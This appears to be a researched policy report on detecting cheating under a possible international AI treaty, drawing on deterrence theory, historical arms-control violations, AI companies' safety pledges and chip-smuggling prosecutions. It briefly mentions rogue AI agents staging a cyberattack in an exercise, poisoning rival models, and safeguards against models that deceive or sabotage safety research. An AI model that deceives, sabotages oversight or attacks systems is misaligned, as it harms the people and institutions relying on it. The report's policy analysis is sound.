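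State A cannot show good faith by accepting a loss that will be the same whatever it does later. An aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding an early attack than a restrained one, so it will accept any such loss that a restrained government would. Expensive cooperation with inspectors at declared sites would have the same weakness as evidence of good faith, since a state with a hidden project would gladly bear the expense too.

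In the model, State B decides whether to attack by estimating p, the chance that State A will use its advantage. It expects to lose pV_B by waiting and c by attacking, so it waits only while p ≤ c/V_B. If c is 20 and V_B is 100, it attacks once p passes 0.20. If it regards defeat as ten times worse, so that V_B is 1,000, it attacks once p passes 0.02.

Patell and Guest derive this limit for a government that is restrained today but may turn aggressive before it gains its advantage, because of an election or because power changes its aims. This result is in some tension with their first one, since a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive government would also restrain one that became aggressive later. The danger they describe remains if the penalty is too small or if future leaders value domination more than anyone expected.

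Ordinary penalties for breaking a promise are probably too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country seemed to gain, and a state with overwhelming power might care little about its reputation abroad. Patell and Guest consider putting chips in escrow. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They also consider guarantees that American AI could not be used for domination. A rival would have to verify that the systems it knew about were harmless and that no others existed before it could believe those guarantees. A covert project would defeat the second check even if the first worked well.

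### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring a breakout with the threat of sabotage instead of relying on promises. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and each state holds back because it expects this. The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating nuclear reply. Under MAIM, however, rivals act before a state achieves dominance, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

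According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a state could escalate against a rival from cyberattacks, to poisoning a model (corrupting it so that it fails or misbehaves), to destroying data centers or chip supply chains. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research and development, as a red line. A state that saw a rival approaching that line would begin with limited disruption and escalate only if the rival continued.

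*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it. Arnold doubts that the United States and China can see enough. They can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm or model architecture is harder to detect because it leaves no comparable physical evidence. Frontier work in the United States alone is spread over at least a dozen laboratories. A breakthrough might come faster than analysts can report it, and spying to monitor a project is hard to tell from spying to copy it. His AI Frontiers essay gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which Washington misreads as a sign that China is racing ahead, so it activates its sabotage plans. Because each side knows that the other may strike after such a misreading, each has a reason to strike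 first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any contest for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say their proposal adds agreed warning steps, talks on red lines and eventually inspection, whereas states would otherwise attack without any of these. They are right about the source of the danger, but an explicit threat of sabotage also gives every state another reason to hide its most advanced work, and an attacker could use the list of facilities declared to inspectors as a list of targets.

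Covert sabotage can also make a government willing to attack on weaker suspicion. If the attacker expects to lose 2 instead of 20, the suspicion needed to justify an attack under the rule from *Demonstrating Restraint* falls from 0.20 to 0.02, provided that the victim does not retaliate. A government might then sabotage a rival on evidence too weak to justify a war, and find that the rival regards the damage as an act of war. The threat of sabotage may deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out, as Hendrycks and Khoja think, but a victim that misidentifies the attacker would retaliate against the wrong state.

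Writing for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raise a different objection. They argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that will not stop, because defending a project takes money away from research and because sabotage aimed at the riskiest methods would steer developers towards safer ones. They also expect attackers to have easier options than bombing every site, since laboratory security is lax and states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Their reply supports MAIM as a way to slow a rival down, which is a more modest aim than deterring it.

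David Abecassis, another critic, argues that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They reply that most projections give a timescale of months to years, and that transparency would let states set an earlier red line if the projections proved wrong.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing because both sides slow down, but it describes how deterrence could weaken. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a state would have to decide whether to use them each time it became suspicious. MAIM is therefore most plausible against a few large, visible, poorly defended data centers. It is much weaker against a covert project, because saboteurs must first find it, and a state that could not find the hidden site might strike the declared ones.

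### What players did in exercises

Tabletop exercises provide some evidence about how officials might react. In these exercises, people play decision-makers and discuss a scripted crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 two-hour sessions in RAND's series, each using one of nine scenarios. They total more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players a session.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to a rival's secret programme. In six runs, players advised the US president, guided by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, within 12 months. Then a leading American company told them that it had already reached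 what it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

Players had to judge whether either claim was true, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage. Players who thought it would bring one favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended countering its progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with China. The exercise supports one step in the path to an attack, which is that people who believe in a lasting first-mover advantage are readier to accept risks to stability. It can't show how two governments would misread each other, because nobody played China and there was no agreement for China to break.

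Other recent exercises have dealt with different dangers:

- Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs in which a simulated US cabinet-level committee faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, put 119 participants through ten runs about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.
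- Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, gave groups of 15 to 20 senior German, Dutch and French officials a crisis in which criminals exploited a government-backed model for cyberattacks.
- CSIS's *Red Kraken*, run by a Washington think tank with members of two committees of the House of Representatives, did include a Chinese side. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played Beijing in a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027.

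### How much a lead or a breach is worth

Surprise and attack both depend on the belief that a lead in AI can become permanent. Mazarr thinks a permanent lead is unlikely because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to yield tested discoveries and manufactured weapons. No single moment would then let one state dominate the other. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that a country that reaches advanced AI second may still pull ahead later. Patell and Guest add that a decisive advantage would require a state to reduce the harm from its rival's retaliation to a tolerable level, which is very hard against a nuclear power.

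Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close. Neither side can settle this from present evidence, and governments may act on the belief that such a lead is possible before the question is settled. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard expecting an overwhelming first-mover advantage as dangerous in itself, because it drives an all-out race. Mazarr reported that neither American officials nor Chinese experts seemed to expect a decisive moment soon, though President Trump's remark about winning AI suggests otherwise.

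Many breaches would also be too small to fight over. An office with 20 H100s would break Scher and colleagues' 16-chip rule, but it would need about four years to reach their training cap. By the reasoning in *Demonstrating Restraint*, such a breach would do a rival far less harm than a war, so a rational rival would not attack even if it were certain of the breach. A state that withdrew over a breach this small would destroy the agreement for little reason, though it would still want to know whether there was one such office or a thousand connected by cable.

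Vagueness about how a state would respond to an attack can make its rivals avoid provoking it. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and that no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Vagueness about whether a state is complying with limits usually has the opposite effect, because its rivals must then prepare for the worst.

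A rival may nevertheless hold back because it doubts what AI can do. Patell and Guest point out that it may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to gain one, and whether the United States would use it. If the rival gives each an even chance, given that the ones before it are true, the probability of all three is about 0.13, below the 0.20 at which the state in the example attacks. If new intelligence raised the first two probabilities to 0.8, the probability of all three would be 0.32, and the rival would attack even though its view of American intentions had not changed.

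## What happened when states pretended to comply with earlier arms agreements?

Every model of cheating needs an assumption about how soon the rival finds out, and for older arms agreements the actual dates are known. Four accusations of cheating are documented well enough to compare: Soviet biological weapons, Iraq's banned weapons, a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk and a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729. The Soviet Union, Russia and Iraq eventually admitted breaches in the first three cases, while Russia still denies the last. By contrast, South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and persuaded inspectors that it had done so.

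### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or transfer biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A British draft had included verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both, according to University of Maryland slides on the Soviet programme (2013). When the Soviet Union ratified the convention, it said it had no biological weapons.

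The Soviet Union was in fact expanding its biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that the decision was made between 1969 and 1971, when leading biologists convinced the government that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug business. Its first deputy director, Ken Alibek, later told a US congressional committee that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and that Biopreparat made up over half of the whole programme (testimony posted by the Federation of American Scientists).

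Few of the staff officially knew what the work was for. According to the Maryland slides, outsiders heard that an institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15 per cent of its work. Staff with more access heard that it was developing defences against germ warfare, which the convention allows. Only holders of the highest clearance learned that the aim was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 employees, there were 30 of them. (One senior scientist thought that only an infant could have failed to guess.)

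The Americans had meanwhile complied but failed to convince Moscow that they had. President Nixon ended the US programme in 1969, and reporters watched the army destroy its stocks. According to Zilinskas, a Soviet minister toured the former laboratories in 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers went on telling Soviet scientists that the US was still making such weapons. Until 1971, according to the Maryland slides, the FBI and the US army had themselves fed Soviet intelligence false documents, some of which suggested that a secret American programme had survived. The known Politburo papers do not mention these documents, so they may have had no effect. Zilinskas also thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme had ended, and that the scientist who did most to promote the Soviet programme wanted money and influence.

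Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention long before they had proof. Anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the Soviet Union answered American protests over the next few years only with denials. David Kelly says in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Britain and the United States had an impressive body of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but that it took a defector to get their leaders' attention. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, about fourteen years after the convention took effect.

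In May 1990 the two governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately, because they did not want to weaken him. He denied everything. When Alibek delivered the written reply to the Soviet foreign ministry, a deputy minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

Gorbachev let British and American teams visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, says the long negotiations beforehand gave the hosts time to clean up. At Obolensk, officials closed the plague laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts claimed that special milling machines were for grinding salt. Alibek, who had taken part on the Soviet side, defected in 1992 and confirmed the deception.

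That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme, and in September Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Agreement, which opened any non-military biological site to visits. Visiting teams went to four sites in late 1993 and early 1994. At three of them they found signs of past weapons work, such as aerosol test chambers and large-scale production in hardened buildings. However, the agreement entitled them to see only four sites. Two of these shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, which Russia would open only if the visitors gave up sites elsewhere. The test-ban talks of 1963 had run into a similar dispute over the number of inspections.

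Russia also insisted on equal access. When it asked to see two Pfizer sites in the United States, the company agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the drug industry's anger was one reason the United States in 2001 rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification to the convention. The teams never got into Russia's military laboratories. The process ended in 1996 with a Russian letter that Washington did not answer. Zilinskas writes that under Vladimir Putin, senior Russian officials have gone back to calling the old programme purely defensive.

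The prospect of inspection alone had some effect. The Maryland slides report that by November 1986 the Politburo was planning to destroy its stockpiles and weapon-filling lines, because a chemical weapons treaty then under negotiation might bring foreign visitors. Research on new agents, which was easier to explain away, continued.

### Iraq's hidden weapons, and the missing ones

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked its declared nuclear material. They found it in order while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings, some at the same research centre as the declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under much stricter inspection, and kept sanctions in place until it did.

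Saddam Hussein at first tried to hide Iraq's entire nuclear programme, according to Iraq Survey Group findings quoted in SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group*. The group was the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. UN and IAEA inspectors uncovered much of the nuclear work within months, but they took four years to uncover the biological programme. By 1995 they had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraqi hospitals could use, and in July of that year Iraq admitted producing biological agents. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan the next month, and Iraq then admitted much more. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Iraq's main biological weapons plant in 1996.

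The Iraq Survey Group's final report concludes that Iraq destroyed most of its chemical weapons stockpile in July 1991 and the rest by the end of that year. It did so in secret, without inspectors present and without records good enough to prove it later. For the rest of the decade, Iraqi officials told the truth about the stockpile but lied about other things, and inspectors could not tell whether the weapons had been destroyed or hidden.

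UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. Both governments gave the weapons as their main reason for the war, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). The Iraq Survey Group found neither stockpiles nor active programmes. The Acronym Institute reports that the group's head, Charles Duelfer, called Saddam's disarmament a "tactical retreat" meant to end the sanctions. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* credits UN inspections with helping to persuade him to disarm. If so, the inspections had largely succeeded before the war began, but the governments that had demanded them did not know this.

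British analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence, published in July 2004, found signs that they later overreacted to that mistake. The review also found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 did not make clear how thin the evidence was. Iraq's proven record of concealment made worst-case estimates easy to believe, and its failure to account for the old stocks looked like further concealment.

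### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards, because a large radar further inland could also help to guide interceptors. In July 1983 an American satellite detected a large inland radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

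The Soviet Union could not hide a ten-storey radar station in Siberia, so it lied about the station's purpose, telling the United States that it would track objects in space. But *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* explains that the site was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and that the radar faced northeast, across Soviet territory. In 1984 the Reagan administration called the station "almost certainly" a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and a year later it called it a definite one.

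Soviet officials privately agreed that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. Vitaly Katayev, an arms adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote this in a December 1986 note that George Washington University has made public. He added that the Americans were disputing the Soviet claim that it was for tracking objects in space. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that in April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly printed a picture from a Swedish commercial satellite service that appeared to confirm the American claim. Outsiders could therefore assess the claim without relying on American intelligence.

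Moscow let American visitors tour the site that year, transferred the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences and offered to turn it into an international space centre. The United States rejected such compromises and demanded the station's complete destruction (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation" of the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). By then the government had decided to dismantle it. The admission came more than six years after the satellite found the radar, but the station never went into service.

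### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 of them and let each other's inspectors verify this until the treaty's inspection period ended in 2001.

In a late 2018 press briefing, published as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats said Russia probably began developing the 9M729 missile by the mid-2000s and started flying it a few years later. The INF Treaty let a state test a missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to Coats, who was then the US Director of National Intelligence, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each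 flight could pass for a legal test, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

Coats did not explain how the United States found out. American officials first raised the matter with Russia in 2013, and the State Department publicly reported a violation every year from 2014. The United States did not reveal which missile it meant until late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Until then, Coats said, Russia had denied any wrongdoing and pressed for details that would show how the Americans knew. Afterwards it acknowledged the missile but denied that it broke the treaty.

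In January 2019 Russia displayed the 9M729 missile and gave its range as 480 km. The general commanding Russia's missile troops and artillery said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, apart from intercontinental ones, had stayed under the treaty limit. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) points out that this contradicted the American account, and argues that the United States had to say exactly where Russia was wrong. That is hard to do without exposing the source of the evidence.

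By then Russia had deployed several battalions of the missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched missile that month. President Putin replied that Russia would build intermediate-range missiles but would not deploy them before the United States did (Arms Control Association's *Russia, China Criticize U.S. Missile Test*), and Russia dropped that promise in 2025.

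Physical evidence emerged much later. Ukrainian prosecutors say that a 9M729 fired in October 2025 flew more than 1,200 km, two and a half times the range Russia had declared. The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that outside specialists identified the missile from photographs of debris, although Reuters could not confirm where or when they were taken. The reported flight makes the declared range much harder to believe, but it can't prove what Russia tested in 2008, since its engineers may have changed the missile in between.

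### A state that inspectors believed

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, while it was outside the NPT, so possessing them did not break that treaty. President F.W. de Klerk ended the programme, and South Africa dismantled the bombs before joining the treaty in July 1991. The government declared its nuclear material to the IAEA but did not disclose that it had built bombs until de Klerk revealed it in March 1993.

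IAEA inspectors then had to check a claim much like Iraq's, that weapons they had never seen no longer existed. South Africa had shredded the bomb designs but kept the daily operating records of its enrichment plant. Inspectors could use these to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant had made and compare this with what they found in storage. The government also let them interview people who had worked on the bombs and go wherever they asked. The inspectors watched engineers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. Later in 1993 the agency reported that it had no reason to doubt that the declared inventory was complete or that the weapons programme was over.

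South Africa's government wanted to be believed, which made verification easier. But its goodwill would have been less convincing if inspectors had not been able to measure its uranium and compare it with the records.

### Who found the violations, and when

The table dates each biological breach from the year its ban took effect (1975 or 1991), the radar breach from the start of construction, and the missile breach from the missile's first test flights.

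| Breach | Decisive source | Time until the finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | A defector | About 14 years | Partial dismantlement; military sites stayed closed |
| Iraq's biological programme after 1991 | Inspectors, then a defector | About 4 years | Inspectors had the main plant demolished |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | A satellite | Several years | Moscow dismantled it before it worked |
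| 9M729 missile | US intelligence, by undisclosed means | About 5 years from the first tests | The treaty ended and Russia kept the missile |

Detection clearly came in time at Krasnoyarsk, where construction was slow enough to leave years for diplomacy. Pasechnik's account came too late to prevent the programme he described, whose newer agents were ready for use by about 1990. The United States knew about the 9M729 before Russia had fielded it in numbers, but knowing this didn't bring Russia back into compliance. Early detection gives the deceived state time to respond, but that state may still have no response that works.

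Satellites were most useful when an object's shape and position revealed its purpose. For laboratories that could have been making vaccines, the decisive evidence came from people who had worked in them. Inspectors mostly confirmed what others had already reported, and Kelly stresses that the visits to Russia depended on intelligence for their baseline. Iraq is an important exception, because inspectors with wide powers found a discrepancy there by checking what the country had imported.

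Detection may not have to be as slow as these dates suggest, because the biological convention never had inspectors and INF Treaty inspections had ended before the 9M729 first flew. But it may also be slower than the dates suggest, because the comparison leaves out any state that cheated and was never caught.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Like the Krasnoyarsk radar, a large data center is big, takes a long time to build and is visible from above. The computing done inside it is more like Biopreparat's work, because permitted and forbidden jobs use the same equipment. If a laboratory splits a forbidden training run into several smaller ones and reports each as legal, its method closely resembles the one used in the 9M729 tests.

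The greatest difference between these treaties and an AI agreement is how quickly violations must be detected. In Gan's model, inspectors must catch a violation within 31 months on average even at the start of a pause, when they have the most time. All the dated findings above took longer. If breaches of an AI agreement took as long to detect, the deceived state would probably have lost the race by the time it found out.

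AI also has far more civilian use. Biopreparat's civilian work was small and served mainly as cover, whereas big data centers serve millions of customers. A forbidden run would be small compared with the legitimate computing around it, and inspectors looking for it would constantly come across commercial secrets. AI companies might react as Pfizer did to two short visits.

Software is also harder to account for than bomb-grade uranium, because it can be copied. Inspectors in South Africa could compare how much uranium the plant had produced with how much was in storage. But anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them to another drive in a few hours without changing the original, so a state that had deleted a forbidden model would have the same problem Iraq had in proving that something no longer exists. Chips are more like uranium, because inspectors can count them.

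Governments ran all the programmes described here, but private companies do most frontier AI work. At least in the United States, their employees change jobs, travel and talk to journalists more freely than Soviet scientists could. An insider might therefore come forward much sooner than Pasechnik did, especially if whistleblower schemes protected them. But a company may deceive its own government, although that can happen even in a state programme. The Maryland slides describe Soviet military and security officials deceiving their own leaders. In 1992, months after ordering an end to the weapons work, Yeltsin complained that he could not find out what was happening because officials were stonewalling his deputies.

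## How have AI firms behaved under the rules and promises they already have?

The companies that a treaty would bind already work under public promises, a few laws and American export controls. None of these sets a cap on the scale of training, so no company has yet had one to cheat on. Their record does show which promises companies keep when nobody checks, and what some people will do to evade a check that could block a sale. A company that breaks a promise has feigned compliance only if it meant to deceive someone, and there is no evidence of that for most of the failures below.

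### Promises that nobody inspects

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for proof in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

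The companies did best where keeping the promise was also good for business. All 16 described what their models could do, for example. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Eleven companies scored zero for securing their model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only 17 is possible, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.

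A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove a breach. On most points the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some of the high scores are just as uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

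Most of the 2023 record is therefore impossible to check, as is compliance with some newer promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to tell each other about threats and dangerous capabilities through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had done so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the forum did not say which companies had shared information, or about what kinds of incident.

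### A promise with a deadline

The promises that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are easier to judge. Sixteen companies, later twenty, agreed to publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks a company would find intolerable and what it would do if a model reached them. The first sixteen had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully met the promise. By November, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

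Meta published its framework in February 2025, and xAI's dates from that August. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index covers seven of the signatories and lists Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed under its old name, Zhipu, as having no framework. Both had broken their promise, but neither was pretending to have kept it, since anyone could see that the document was missing.

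A published framework may still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has kept its word. The scores also cover only what the companies wrote down. The index lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but the evidence for this is Anthropic's own answer to a survey.

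The index is better known for its grades. Seven outside reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F each. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their weights. The grades are a poor guide to honesty because they measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. DeepSeek, for example, got an F but could not have broken the Seoul commitments, because it never signed them.

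### A pledge withdrawn in public

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

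On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy, which replaced that pledge with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations alone. The company also promised regular reports on the risks of its models, with some outside review. One executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

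The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as the company going back on its commitments. People who joined or supported Anthropic because of the pledge may well feel misled. But the policy had always allowed for revision, and Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, so a rival government would have known from that day that the pledge no longer held. The executive's reason for the change is also the reason an honest party leaves an agreement in the payoff model.

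OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now say they would support a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of them has defined what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide. It is almost impossible for them to break this promise, because its conditions may never be met.

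### The dispute over California's law

California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026).

In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore called for safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place before release.

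OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously over long periods, according to Fortune. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model. There is no known ruling on the question.

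Whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on which reading is right. It stated its reading openly, which counts against an intention to deceive. But it clarified the rule in the same report that applied it to a product OpenAI wanted to sell, and a regulator would be unwise to let a company in that position interpret the rule. Under a treaty, each government would also be tempted to interpret the limits that bind it in its own favour.

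### Smuggled chips

The clearest evidence of deliberate deception comes from export controls, which restrict physical goods and carry prison sentences. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. Suppliers must know the end user, the organisation that will run the chips, so smugglers invent one. A front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names a customer in a country where the sale needs no licence, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the goods on to China. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) counts eleven people whom prosecutors charged in four cases between November 2025 and October 2026. Two have pleaded guilty, but most of what follows is allegation.

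| Defendants | Charges announced | Alleged scale | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people linked to Janford Realtor | November 2025 | Hundreds of chips | A Florida property firm as the buyer, and false shipping papers |
| Three people linked to Super Micro Computer | March 2026 | Servers worth at least $510 million | A pass-through company, forged documents and dummy equipment |
| The owner of Earthmade Computer | October 2026 | Servers worth more than $300 million | False customers in Malaysia and Singapore |

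The money for the Janford purchases was wired from China, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. In the Earthmade case, one purchase order covered 27 servers with H100 chips, and the packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly wrote to a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of newer Nvidia chips (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

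The Super Micro case is the closest to cheating on a treaty. Prosecutors say that a senior vice president, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and a sales manager directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers worth $2.5 billion between 2024 and 2025. The FBI says the defendants staged bogus equipment so that the company would pass an audit of its inventory (Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026)). Fortune (2026), citing the indictment, reports that in August 2025 a broker sent Liaw a link about arrests for chip smuggling, and that Liaw replied with sobbing emojis and kept working. If a court accepts this evidence, the defendants feigned compliance, because they knowingly broke the rule and staged a false display for the auditors. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, which says the men's alleged conduct broke its policies, so the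 men may have deceived their employer as well as their government.

Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers the period up to the end of 2025, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

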